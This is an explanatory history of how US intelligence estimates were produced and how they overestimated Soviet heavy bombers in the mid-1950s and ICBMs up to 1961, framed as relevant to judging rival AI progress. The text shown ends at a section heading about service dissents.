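# Misjudged rival weapons programs, their policy consequences, and what they imply for judging rival AI progress

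## What does it mean to misjudge a rival's weapons program?

Governments work hard to find out which weapons other states have, which they are building and how they intend to use them. Those states usually hide this information, so analysts have to judge from partial evidence and are sometimes wrong. An overestimate is a judgement that a rival's program is larger, better or further along than it is, or that one exists when none does. An underestimate is the opposite error, and at the extreme analysts miss the program entirely. Two especially well-known American overestimates are the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build far more heavy bombers than it did, and the October 2002 estimate that credited Iraq with weapons it did not have.

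Governments act on such judgements long before anyone can check them. The same difficulty now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). A state considering holding back its own AI development has to judge how far its rivals have got, and may have to decide before it can be sure.

### Who writes an estimate

In the United States, the most formal judgement of this kind is the national intelligence estimate (NIE), a text that the intelligence agencies agree on jointly and that records their disagreements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, calls NIEs their most authoritative written assessments on national security. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Intelligence Estimates* that an NIE is not a net assessment, which directly compares American and foreign capabilities and plans. NIEs cover only foreign developments. An NIE may estimate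 how many bombers a rival has, but someone else has to compare that number with the American force to determine whether there is a "gap".

Much of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from Sherman Kent, who chaired the Board of National Estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1952 to 1967. As Kent (1975) described it, a request usually came from the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. Kent's office then wrote "terms of reference", a list of questions the paper had to answer, whether or not anyone had the facts to do so. Research staffs in the State Department, the armed services and elsewhere sent contributions, which a small CIA staff turned into a short draft with its conclusions at the front. Representatives of the agencies went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. Finally, the heads of the agencies settled the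 text at a meeting chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence.

An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks, and a large one on Soviet forces could take six to eight months. The annual papers on the Soviet military had to be ready in November or December to fit the US budget cycle. Defence planners also wanted numbers for three, five and sometimes ten years ahead, which Kent's office would never have volunteered.

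An agency head who could not accept a passage could dissent in a footnote. The Director had the final say over the text, so the agencies could not outvote him. Even if three of them jointly opposed Kent's board, their view went into the footnote. Kent thought this right to dissent made a clear text possible, because without it the agencies would have bargained every contested sentence down to a platitude, or the losers would have rebelled and wrecked the system. Critics said the agencies bargained anyway and reduced the estimates to what all of them could accept. Kent, who was defending an institution he had run, rejected the charge but admitted that some crisp sentences became less sharp as the agencies worked toward agreement.

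A dissent is useful as a sign that informed people disagreed, but the dissenters did not necessarily have better evidence. Some dissents rested on little more than instinct, and Kent suspected that others were motivated by the dissenting service's budget. When the US Air Force hoped for money to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft, it dissented from any comment that the Soviets had little interest in building one. Kent did not think all of this was cynical, because officers who had spent their careers equating their service's strength with the nation's safety could read the evidence that way in good faith.

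The system also needs people who are willing to disagree on the record. Curlee (2026) argued in *What They Want to Hear* that American intelligence officers were learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances to keep silent.

William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, abolished Kent's office in 1973 after a dispute over the estimates. *Breaking the ONE* (2022) dates the dispute back to 1960. The National Intelligence Council, founded in 1979, now produces the NIEs. An ODNI directive, *National Intelligence Council* (2008), allows the council's senior officers to require any agency to supply analysis for an estimate.

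These estimates go to a few powerful readers, including the president, the National Security Council and senior officials in the foreign and defence departments. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* lists congressional leaders among those who typically request them. In the 1950s, a few hundred copies of a "Secret" estimate went out. President Kennedy limited one especially sensitive paper on Soviet forces to a hundred copies.

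### What "probably" and "we judge" mean

In March 1951 the agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all approved the sentence, and their odds ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

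Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale that matched terms to odds. "Almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, give or take six points, and "probable" meant about 75 per cent, give or take twelve. "Chances about even" meant 50 per cent, "probably not" 30 and "almost certainly not" 7. They kept "possible", used on its own, for things that could happen but for which the evidence supported no odds. "We believe" and "we estimate" came to count as equivalents of "probable", and Kent hoped that readers would take "we judge" in the same sense. On his scale, a claim that opens with "we believe" has roughly a one in four chance of being false.

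Kent never got the agencies to adopt his scale. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed how people understood such terms and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other terms. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) now gives the agencies an official scale of seven bands, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. But a former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief recalled that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had handled used it.

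ODNI also tells analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. Analysts might think it likely that a rival has fifty launchers but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one source nobody can check. The National Intelligence University counts the 2002 Iraq estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it.

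If analysts judge well and give 75 per cent odds to many claims, about a quarter of those claims will turn out to be false. One miss is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning, though a run of misses in the same direction is much stronger evidence.

### Existence, scale, timing and quality

An estimate can be wrong about whether a program exists, how large it is, when it will produce usable weapons, and how good those weapons will be. Analysts can get existence wrong by warning of a program that is not real (a false alarm) or by failing to report one that is (a missed program). Errors about size are wrong counts of, for example, the rival's factories, warheads or aircraft. Timing usually means the date a weapon enters service, and an error of two years can leave a defence unfinished when the threat arrives. Quality covers range, accuracy, reliability and anything else that determines whether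 the weapon works in war.

Analysts can be right on one of these and badly wrong on another. They may know that a rival is developing a missile and predict its first flight to the month, but overestimate tenfold how many missiles the rival will eventually have. Calling the whole estimate "wrong" hides what they got right, which could help explain why the rest failed.

Some errors are also easier to detect than others. For almost three years from 1956, Kent's office reviewed the accuracy of about a hundred old estimates. According to Kent, the reviewers could score quantities and dates, including when new weapons came into service. They had much less success with vaguer judgements, and too often they could compare an old estimate only with a newer one.

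### Capability, intention and deployment

A state's capability is what it could build or do with its factories, materials and skills. Its intention is what its leaders have decided, or would decide, to do. Its weapons are deployed when they are in place and ready for use, not merely tested or produced.

Kent used the example of an airfield to show that analysts can know some things about a rival with more certainty than others. A reconnaissance photograph shows a new runway 10,000 feet long, which is close to fact. The parked aircraft and the layout of the buildings suggest a military base, but this is a judgement about something the other side knows and the analyst does not. The other side's leaders may not have decided whether to lengthen the runway for strategic bombers, in which case better photographs would not settle the question.

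In a March 1956 estimate of Soviet forces through mid-1959, which the CIA has since published, US intelligence agencies warned readers that they were estimating "gross capabilities", the probable maximum scale of attack before any combat losses. They believed that the Soviet Union could acquire the forces they described and was likely to do so, but they could not say with confidence that it would have them by 1959. A hurried reader could easily mistake such a maximum for a forecast.

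Suppose a country called Norland builds a shipyard with four covered halls, each able to produce a submarine every six months. Analysts in neighbouring Sudland count the halls, estimate the building time, and correctly conclude that Norland can build eight submarines a year, or forty in five years. They then assume that Norland wants as many submarines as it can get, and forecast a fleet of forty. But Norland's admirals find the first boats too noisy, its finance ministry wants the halls for merchant ships, and after five years the navy has six submarines. The analysts judged Norland's capability correctly, but their forecast of deployment also depended on a mistaken assumption about its intentions, which more careful counting of the halls would not have exposed.

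### How the truth comes out, and why it misleads

The evidence that settles an argument about a rival's weapons program tends to arrive late and from a few kinds of sources. Aerial and satellite imagery is strongest on scale and deployment because analysts can count large objects in the open, such as bombers on a runway, but it shows little of what happens inside a laboratory. Defectors can describe hidden work and the reasons for it, but each has seen only part of a program and may exaggerate or lie. Inspectors can enter buildings, take samples and question staff. They have trouble proving that there are no weapons, since an empty building does not show that the weapons never existed or that nobody moved them. Government archives, once opened, can reveal what leaders decided, though often decades later and with gaps.

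People who know how something turned out overestimate how foreseeable it was, so past errors look easier to avoid than they were. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. A reader who knows Norland had six submarines will pick out the one report of noisy engines as the obvious clue. But at the time, the analysts had that report among hundreds of others, many of which pointed to a large fleet. The reader may also forget that the analysts qualified their estimate with "probably".

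Selection bias makes this worse, because historians and official inquiries study failures far more than routine successes. Counting every judgement would not give a fair score either. Kent cited a calculation by his colleague Abbot Smith that by 1969 the NIEs contained at least 25,000 judgements. Even if 95 per cent had proved correct, Smith saw no cause for pride, because most had been too easy. A score has to focus on the important judgements, and people disagree about which those are.

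Readers can judge an old estimate more fairly by asking what evidence the analysts had at the time, what odds they gave and whether anyone read the same evidence differently. Recorded dissents help because they were written before the outcome was known, though a dissenter may have been right by luck.

### What governments do with an estimate

Misjudging a rival's weapons program can have three main consequences. A government that expects a rival to have many weapons may begin an arms buildup of its own. It may also start a preventive war, attacking to stop the rival from acquiring a weapon even though the rival is not about to attack. Or it may underestimate the danger and become complacent, neglecting its defences or failing to challenge a program it could have slowed.

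A bad estimate does not necessarily cause the bad policy that follows it. The government may have wanted the weapons or the war for other reasons and used the estimate to argue for them. To show that the error mattered, one has to show that officials would have acted differently on an accurate estimate. The size of the error is a poor guide to whether it mattered, since a small error may be enough to change a close decision and a huge one may change nothing.

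Arms buildups carry a further danger, which scholars of international politics call the security dilemma. A state arms to defend itself, but its neighbour cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms too. Both can end up less safe although neither wanted to attack. An overestimate can start this cycle even if the rival has not begun a buildup. If Sudland wrongly expects Norland to build forty submarines and orders destroyers to hunt them, Norland, which had planned on six, may take fright and build twenty. Sudland's analysts will then point to the twenty as proof they were right to worry, and only Norland's archives could show that their forecast had helped to produce the fleet.

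## Why did the United States expect hundreds of Soviet heavy bombers?

In the mid-1950s, bombers were the main way to deliver nuclear weapons to another continent. American bombers could already reach the Soviet Union, and officials in Washington wanted to know when Soviet bombers could attack the United States in large numbers. Fear of a Soviet lead, called the "bomber gap", grew out of forecasts made between 1955 and 1957 that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers within a few years.

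The dispute centred on two Soviet heavy bombers, which the West code-named Bison and Bear. The Bison was a four-engine jet that looked comparable to the American B-52. The Bear had turboprop engines, in which a turbine drives a propeller. The twin-engine Badger, a medium bomber, could reach North America only on a one-way flight.

The agencies' expectations were modest at first. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s, analysts assumed that Soviet designers would move step by step from a copy of the wartime American B-29 to a large jet and reach mass production by the end of the decade. A 1954 estimate projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. The Soviet Air Force had shown little interest in heavy bombers before the Second World War, and afterward it seemed to prefer aircraft for use in Europe and Asia.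 Even so, the analysts took for granted that it wanted an intercontinental bomber force and asked only when it would acquire one.

### How ten aircraft became forty

Observers first saw the Bison at the May Day parade in Moscow in 1954. At an air display the next year, Soviet pilots flew about ten Bisons past the reviewing stand, circled out of sight and came back in different formations. Those ten were probably all the Bisons that existed. The observers thought they had seen at least 20.

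Analysts then allowed for aircraft that had stayed on the ground, because an air force can rarely fly all its aircraft on one day. From 20 in the air, they inferred that up to 40 were in service. The repeated flypast had already doubled the true number, and this allowance doubled it again. Such an allowance makes sense for an established force, in which some aircraft are under repair or otherwise unavailable, but it works badly for a few new aircraft prepared for a parade.

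Some details of the display are uncertain. The CIA's history of the estimates dates it to May Day in one passage and to Aviation Day in another. In a history of its U-2 spy plane, the CIA (1992) writes that reports of more than 30 Bisons over the spring and summer of 1955 were all sightings of the same ten aircraft. Soviet pilots also showed three Bears at the Tushino air show that July. Analysts concluded that Soviet factories were already producing both types in series.

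### From a count to a forecast

To get from forty Bisons to the hundreds they soon forecast, the agencies relied on assumptions about how quickly Soviet factories would build more. Analysts used production curves, which project how a factory's output will grow as its workers gain practice. Any error in the first count carries through such a projection.

Suppose a factory builds ten bombers in its first year and continues at that rate. After five years it will have built 50. If analysts at the end of the first year think it has built 40, they will forecast 200. If they also assume that a second factory starts a year after the first and builds 40 a year, they will forecast 360.

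According to the CIA's U-2 history, General Nathan Twining, the Air Force Chief of Staff, told a Senate committee in early 1956 that Bisons already outnumbered American B-52s. He added that the Soviets could maintain this lead for some time "if they keep on the production curve we are now predicting".

That March the agencies agreed on NIE 11-56, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), which contained the warning about "gross capabilities". They judged that Soviet bomber units had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in January 1956. They expected the units to have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959, out of a total production of about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears. They calculated that the Soviet Union could then launch about 815 bombers of all types in a first attack on the United States, and that as many as 640 could arrive.

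To reach the predicted totals, Soviet factories would have had to build roughly 26 heavy bombers a month for three and a half years. Evidence available in 1957 indicated that the Bison plant had produced 65 aircraft by the middle of that year. If the ten at the 1955 display were all that existed then, the plant built only a little over two a month after that.

The agencies admitted that they lacked the evidence to estimate "with a confidence that satisfies us" how large a bomber force Soviet leaders planned to have. They assumed that existing units would stay at their current strength, with new types replacing old ones. In January 1956 those units still had 760 Bulls, the piston-engined copies of the B-29. The agencies expected every Bull to be gone by mid-1959, leaving hundreds of places for newer aircraft to fill.

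They also reasoned from what they thought Soviet leaders needed. They believed those leaders would consider it mandatory to strengthen their ability to attack American nuclear forces, and would have to rely mainly on aircraft until missiles were ready. So they expected the Soviets to put substantial effort into long-range bombers. But a state can want to threaten its rival and still decide that the available bomber is not worth building in large numbers.

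In the foreword, the agencies listed developments that might upset the forecast, including a change in Soviet production goals and a decision to concentrate on guided missiles, so readers could tell that the numbers might fall. But the conclusions gave single figures for 1959 rather than ranges.

### What the U-2 photographed

In June 1956, President Eisenhower approved U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, chiefly to learn whether the claims about Soviet bombers and missiles were true. The U-2 was an unarmed CIA aircraft that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Its pilots made five flights over the country between 4 and 10 July. On the first, the pilot crossed several major airfields so that analysts could count the Bison bombers there. The next day, another pilot photographed the Fili plant in Moscow, which built the Bison, and the airfield at Ramenskoye, where crews tested it. Eisenhower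 halted the flights on 10 July, when the Soviet government protested.

CIA photo interpreters worked on the film until the end of August. According to the CIA, the July flights had covered nine long-range bomber bases, and the interpreters found no Bisons at any of them. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union possessed almost 100 Bisons.

The CIA historians' finding of no Bisons at nine bases deserves more weight than accounts in which a U-2 photographed a large group of them at a single base, because the historians worked from the mission folders. Temple (2019), in *?Soviet Airfield?*, places that base at Saratov-Engels and the flight on 5 July, while a popular version places 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad on 9 July. Neither fits the flight routes in the CIA's history. The pilot on 5 July flew just over 200 kilometres beyond Moscow, but Saratov is about 700 kilometres from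 Moscow. On 9 July the U-2s flew over Eastern Europe, Ukraine and Belorussia; the Leningrad flight was five days earlier.

That finding was less conclusive than it sounds, because the U-2s had missed many of the home bases for Soviet long-range bombers, of which the agencies had counted about 25 in March. The Soviet Union certainly had some Bisons. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), an estimate of how far the Soviet Union might be misleading American intelligence, noted that competent observers had seen 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together on 26 April 1956. The photographs made a fleet of 100 Bisons much harder to believe in, but they could not show how many Bisons Soviet leaders meant to build.

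### Deliveries bring the forecasts down

The forecasts kept rising for a little longer. The agencies approved their next large estimate, NIE 11-4-56, on 2 August 1956, before the interpreters had finished with the film. In it, they forecast about 800 heavy bombers in service by mid-1960. They had argued over the text since 7 May, and the CIA's *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-4-56* (1956) lists current heavy bomber strength and the future size of the long-range force among the hardest issues to resolve.

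The August 1956 estimate had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in service by mid-1957. By that spring, the agencies could compare part of the forecast with the aircraft Soviet factories had delivered. *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), a May memorandum from the CIA's estimates staff, put the probable numbers at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. These were close to the numbers the agencies had thought were in service in January 1956.

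The staff agreed that the forecast of 800 bombers was now in doubt but advised against correcting it at once. They expected better evidence on production within months, and they doubted that a new bomber figure should be published without the submarine and missile forecasts that normally went with it. The old forecast therefore stood until the next annual estimate.

That estimate, NIE 11-4-57, came late in 1957 and is printed in full in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. The agencies now had what they called "unusually good evidence" on the one plant known to be building Bisons. Together with weaker evidence on Bears, it suggested that about 50 Bisons and 40 Bears were in service. But the agencies gave a range of 90 to 150 heavy bombers for mid-1957. The upper end required, among other things, a second Bison factory, and they admitted having almost no evidence of one.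 They still forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers (aircraft that refuel others in flight) by mid-1960.

This estimate also carried dissents in opposite directions. The Air Force's intelligence chief wanted a higher forecast, counting all 400 to 600 aircraft as bombers and adding another 300 to 350 tankers. His Army counterpart and the Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought the main forecast contradicted the evidence because, they wrote, even its lower figures required an increase in production and there was no sign of one. Budgets may have influenced both views, but the Army and the Joint Staff had the stronger argument because they started from what factories were delivering.

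In 1958 the majority moved most of the way to that position. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son to the White House staff secretary, compares the new forecasts with those of 1957. The agencies now believed that Soviet leaders had probably decided within the past year or two not to build up rapidly with the existing heavy bombers.

| Estimate | Heavy bombers forecast |
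|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 (1954) | About 100 by mid-1959, jets only |
| NIE 11-56 (March 1956) | 700 by mid-1959 |
| NIE 11-4-56 (August 1956) | About 800 by mid-1960 |
| NIE 11-4-57 (1957) | 250–450 by mid-1959 and 400–600 by mid-1960, including tankers |
| NIE 11-4-58 (1958) | 100–150 in 1959 and 100–200 in 1960, including tankers |
| **What the Soviet Union built** | **Fewer than 100 Bisons in all; about 100 Bears kept in service** |

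The 1954 forecast, made before the 1955 displays, was more accurate than any other until 1958. That may have been luck, since analysts had less evidence then. But the evidence that arrived in 1955 made the forecasts worse, because it seemed to confirm a large program and analysts had few independent facts to check it against.

The agencies overestimated the number of heavy bombers but underestimated the number of medium bombers. In March 1956 they forecast 700 Badgers by mid-1959, but by mid-1957 they believed the Soviet Union already had about 850. They had expected 1,400 long-range bombers of all kinds by 1959, and in 1957 they put the existing force at about 1,500. Soviet leaders did want a large bomber force, but most of its aircraft were better suited to targets in Europe and Asia than to attacks on the United States.

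### A public dispute without the evidence

Press reports on the 1955 sightings had led members of Congress to call for investigations, and in April 1956 a Senate subcommittee opened hearings on American airpower. The subcommittee, chaired by Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat and former Secretary of the Air Force, heard 100 witnesses. *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, February 1957) reprints its conclusions that the Soviet Union had more jet heavy bombers than the United States and was building them faster. As evidence, the senators cited the 1955 May Day display, where they believed more such bombers had flown in a single formation than the United States had yet produced.

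By then CIA interpreters had been finished with the U-2 film for about five months. But Eisenhower had forbidden any mention of the U-2 program outside the executive branch, so when the CIA began to give Congress lower figures for Bison production in November 1956, it could not say where they came from. Without an explanation, some members reasonably suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money, or that the White House had ordered lower ones to hold down spending.

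Secrecy also kept many of the analysts who worked on estimates from seeing the photographs, which the CIA's historians judge would have helped them greatly. The CIA's Office of Security gave access only to people in particular posts and considered the information too sensitive for CIA publications. These restrictions may be one reason the forecasts fell so slowly after the summer of 1956, though the historians do not trace their effect on any particular number.

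The Air Force wanted more B-52s. Twining testified that he had requested six additional wings, or about 300 aircraft, and the subcommittee complained that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had held up the request for months. As a partial concession, the administration raised the planned B-52 production rate from 17 to 20 a month, but it later cut the rate to 15. According to the CIA, the U-2 photographs allowed the White House to refuse Air Force requests for more bombers to "catch up" with the Soviets.

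The overestimate therefore had a smaller effect on the bomber force than its size might suggest. Three more aircraft a month would have added 36 in a year, while Twining wanted 300. The case for those 300 also did not depend entirely on the Soviet numbers. Witnesses told the subcommittee that matching the Soviet force was not enough, because American bombers had to survive a surprise attack and still retaliate. Some of them would probably have asked for more B-52s even if the estimates had been accurate, although they would have found it harder to persuade Congress.

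### Soviet deception and American assumptions

Soviet deception at the 1955 flypast, a common explanation of the bomber gap, does not fully explain the March 1956 forecast of 400 heavy bombers. The flypast certainly misled American observers, and the CIA's history of the estimates suggests that the Soviets had made a special effort for the occasion. But if the observers had correctly counted ten Bisons and made the same allowance for aircraft on the ground, they would have inferred about 20, and the forecast would still have required another 380 that nobody had seen.

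In their 1957 estimate on deception, the agencies accepted that much of their evidence on bombers could have been false, and that faking it would not have been very costly. They still thought it unlikely that deception had inflated their figure for mid-1956, which was about 40 aircraft of each type, because the Soviets had passed up easy ways to make the number look larger. The Soviets had also let the Americans obtain evidence that lowered the estimate, though they could have withheld or altered much of it. This argument counts against a sustained campaign of deception, but it does not rule out a single misleading display.

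The agencies wrote in the same paper that analysts can deceive themselves by accepting new reports partly because they fit an established picture, and that the more elaborate the picture becomes, the more readily people reject reports that contradict it. The bomber estimates fit this description. Analysts expected the Soviet Union to follow the American path and build a large intercontinental bomber force, so they saw ten Bisons as the start of one. When deliveries fell short, the agencies lowered their near-term numbers but continued for another year to predict a steep rise afterward.

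Most of the error, by far, came from these assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted. They apparently were never satisfied with the Bison, and by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had said publicly that manned bombers were losing their importance. The agencies discussed his statements in NIE 11-4-57 and found it hard to dismiss them as propaganda, because the Soviet press had printed them for readers at home. They also thought he might be covering up production delays or belittling the American bomber force. They could not tell which explanation was right, so his statements, the clearest public evidence of Soviet intentions, did little to lower the forecast that year.

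## Why were Soviet long-range missiles overestimated until 1961?

American intelligence agencies recognised that the Soviet Union was turning from heavy bombers to missiles, but then made much the same mistake again. They forecast that it would have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles able to reach another continent, years earlier than it did. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test, and in the following weeks Soviet rockets carried the first artificial satellites, Sputniks I and II, into orbit. Many Americans feared a large Soviet lead, which they called the "missile gap".

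By the usual count, the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers (the pads and equipment used to fire the missiles) in mid-1961. Sixteen months earlier, American intelligence agencies had forecast 140 to 200 for that date. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history by Parkinson and Potter that the CIA released in 2011, takes the count of four from a later American analysis of the whole Soviet program in the 1960s. That count is a reconstruction by the same intelligence community that had made the error, and does not come from Soviet archives.

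### The numbers come down

The agencies made their greatest overestimate in December 1957, two months after the first Sputnik, according to a 1968 review by CIA official Howard Stoertz, included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). In a special estimate, they judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. They thought the Soviets were giving the program "an extremely high priority" and might be running it on a "crash" basis.

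Over the next two years they backed away from their figures slowly, as Stoertz wrote they had intended. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft met to review the evidence. The previous November it had expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by July 1959, but the Soviets had carried out only 15 by the time it met. The panel concluded that the program was moving at a "deliberate" pace. It still thought that the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles deployed and ready by late 1962, so the shortage of tests changed the expected date more than the expected size of the force.

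In February 1960 the agencies made launchers the main measure of Soviet strength in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). Six months later, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they could not agree on a single forecast and set out three possible programs. The last two estimates in the table are the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), from June, and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), from September.

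| Estimate | Main figure | Unit | Dissents and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57 (December 1957) | Up to 500 by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | Missiles | A force the Soviets could have, not a firm forecast |
| NIE 11-8-59 (February 1960) | 140–200 in mid-1961 | Launchers with missiles | Army and Navy near the low end; State Department, Air Force and Joint Staff near the high end |
| NIE 11-8-60 (August 1960) | 400 in mid-1963 | Launchers | Air Force 700; State Department and Joint Staff between 400 and 700; Army and Navy 200 |
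| NIE 11-8-61 (June 1961) | 50–100 in mid-1961 | Launchers | Air Force at least 120; State Department 75–125; Army and Navy "a few" |
| NIE 11-8/1-61 (September 1961) | 10–25 at that time | Launchers | Air Force about 50 |
| **Later count** | **4 in mid-1961, 91 in mid-1963** | **Launchers** | **From the analysis Parkinson and Potter cite** |

The change of unit from missiles to launchers makes the first drop in the estimates look steeper than it was. In February 1960 the agencies assumed that the Soviets would keep some missiles in reserve, so their estimate of 140 to 200 launchers corresponded to 175 to 270 missiles in military units. Measured in missiles, the estimate had fallen by about half to two thirds since 1957. The drop between February 1960 and September 1961 was far larger, and nearly all of it came in the last year of that period.

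### What the agencies knew about the missile

Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, described the problem in a note of 14 February 1961. He wrote it to help the Director of Central Intelligence brief Congress, but it remained an unpublished draft. Kent wrote that the agencies were on "reasonably firm ground" when they discussed the Soviet ICBM's development and performance. They monitored the firings, had photographs of the test range, and were confident they had detected virtually every successful launch. American scientists and engineers outside the agencies had checked their conclusions.

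By June 1961 analysts could describe the Soviet missile in some detail. It was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas and probably had to travel by rail. Its liquid propellants could not stay in the missile for long, so each launch site needed storage equal to at least five large rail tank cars for every missile. A launching complex would take 18 to 24 months to build.

Kent called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that the agencies would rather have given no numbers. They could have waited for better evidence on a less important weapon. But in his view the ICBM was the one threat to American security that the United States could not answer, so "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers".

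Kent's argument explains why the agencies gave numbers, but not why their range was so narrow. If the evidence was as poor as he wrote, an honest range for mid-1961 would have run from a handful of launchers to a few hundred. The agencies instead gave a range of 140 to 200, which looked like a measurement with a modest margin of error.

### From an assumed factory to 140 launchers

The February 1960 estimate shows how the agencies filled the gap. They began by working out a "best" and a "worst" case for the missile's performance. In the best case, half of the missiles would land within three nautical miles of their targets and 75 per cent would work properly in flight. In the worst, the figures were five nautical miles and 55 per cent.

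They then calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need to be confident of wrecking the American forces that could strike back. The main targets were Strategic Air Command bomber bases, command posts and unprotected missile sites. In mid-1961, the planners would need 225 missiles on launchers if the missiles were the best version and 470 if they were the worst. Destroying missile sites with protective shelters as well would raise those numbers to 480 and 1,340.

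The agencies thought a force of 480 missiles would require a crash program, and they saw no sign of one. They concluded that the Soviets had a more limited goal, a force big enough for "a substantial deterrent and pre-emptive attack capability", where "pre-emptive" meant striking an enemy who was about to strike first. This was a plausible guess about what the Soviets wanted, but the agencies could not derive a specific number of missiles from it.

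The agencies based their estimate of 140 to 200 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1961 on assumed production rates. For the low figure, they assumed that one large plant was already assembling ICBMs and would increase its output to 15 a month, while construction crews would increase their pace to nine launchers a month. The high figure assumed that a second plant would start six to nine months after the first. The range seemed reasonable because the agencies also assumed that the Soviets wanted a substantial deterrent, and judged that Soviet planners would regard either force as one.

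The agencies' calculation of what Soviet planners needed had little effect on their forecast. In an advance copy of the CIA's February conclusions, they estimated that an attack on bomber bases and unprotected missile sites would require 400 to 500 launchers. They lowered this to 225 to 470 in the final text but left the forecast at 140 to 200. By August they conceded that such calculations gave results "too various to provide a reliable basis" for estimating how many ICBMs the Soviets wanted.

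Reasoning from assumed Soviet needs could also produce a good forecast. In February 1960 the agencies used it to forecast about 250 launchers by mid-1961 for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe and parts of Asia but not the United States. By September 1961 they had firmly identified about 50 sites for these missiles, and the CIA estimated that there were 250 to 300 launchers in total. As with bombers, the Soviet Union had built many missiles for targets closer to home. But in 1960 the agencies could not have known from the method itself that their medium-range forecast was sound and their ICBM forecast was not.

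### The missing factory

In early 1960, an interagency working group looked for a Soviet plant that was making ICBMs in quantity. It reported in the Guided Missile and Astronautics Intelligence Committee's *Evaluation of Evidence on Soviet ICBM Production* (1960) that it could not identify any, but it still concluded that one or more must exist.

The group inferred from the pace of testing that the Soviets had a production line for ICBMs. Soviet crews had fired 22 in the 15 months since January 1959, including three in each of three months. The group reasoned that keeping up that pace, while allowing for missiles used in other ways, required at least three new missiles a month, which it thought was more than a development workshop could produce. It went further and concluded "with considerable confidence" that the plant had been delivering missiles for operational use since the second half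 of 1959.

The last step was much weaker than the ones before it, because a factory can supply a test range without supplying combat units. The group itself acknowledged that it could not tell from the firings whether output exceeded what testing required. The Army's intelligence chief made the same objection in August, writing that there was no evidence of ICBM production beyond the needs of research and development.

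Khrushchev announced in January 1959 that "series production" of ICBMs had begun. On 5 February he went further and claimed that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA analysts studied his claims, and in June two senior analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, wrote a paper that accepted mass production as fact.

Khrushchev's fairly accurate remarks about the decline of the bomber had done little to lower the earlier bomber forecasts. But analysts believed him when he boasted about missiles, perhaps because he was confirming what they already expected.

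### Looking for launch sites

The search for launch sites went no better. In February 1960 Inlow told Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, that the agencies had not identified any. By April another interagency group had examined about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, in Soviet Central Asia, and classed four other places as "possible" and none as "probable". The Air Force kept its own list of suspected sites, and the committee had to formally request the evidence behind it.

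According to Stoertz, the estimators held that they could not take a lack of firm evidence of deployment to mean a lack of deployment. They had some reason for this, since U-2 pilots had photographed only part of a very large country and Soviet security was strict. The more likely a search is to find deployed missiles, the more its failure should lower the estimate.

Proctor and Inlow were less comfortable. They asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States, and used the answers to work out what a program of 500 Soviet ICBMs would involve. Inlow thought it would take many factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000. Gaps in the photography could explain why nobody had seen a particular launch pad, but not easily why such a large effort had left so few traces of any kind.

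By June 1961 the agencies had lowered their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 50 and 100 launchers, which they thought were spread across 10 to 15 complexes. But they had direct evidence of only two to four complexes, which would have held 8 to 24 launchers at the four to six per complex that the agencies thought typical. Most of the estimated force was therefore an allowance for sites they supposed they had missed, much as observers of the 1955 flypast had allowed for bombers left on the ground.

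Even the two best-supported sites, Plesetsk and Polyarnyy Ural in the north-west, were uncertain. The majority believed that both had been ready for use since about January 1960. Parkinson and Potter write that the Soviets were building an ICBM complex at Plesetsk but abandoned work at Polyarnyy Ural during 1959.

### The Air Force dissents high and the Army low

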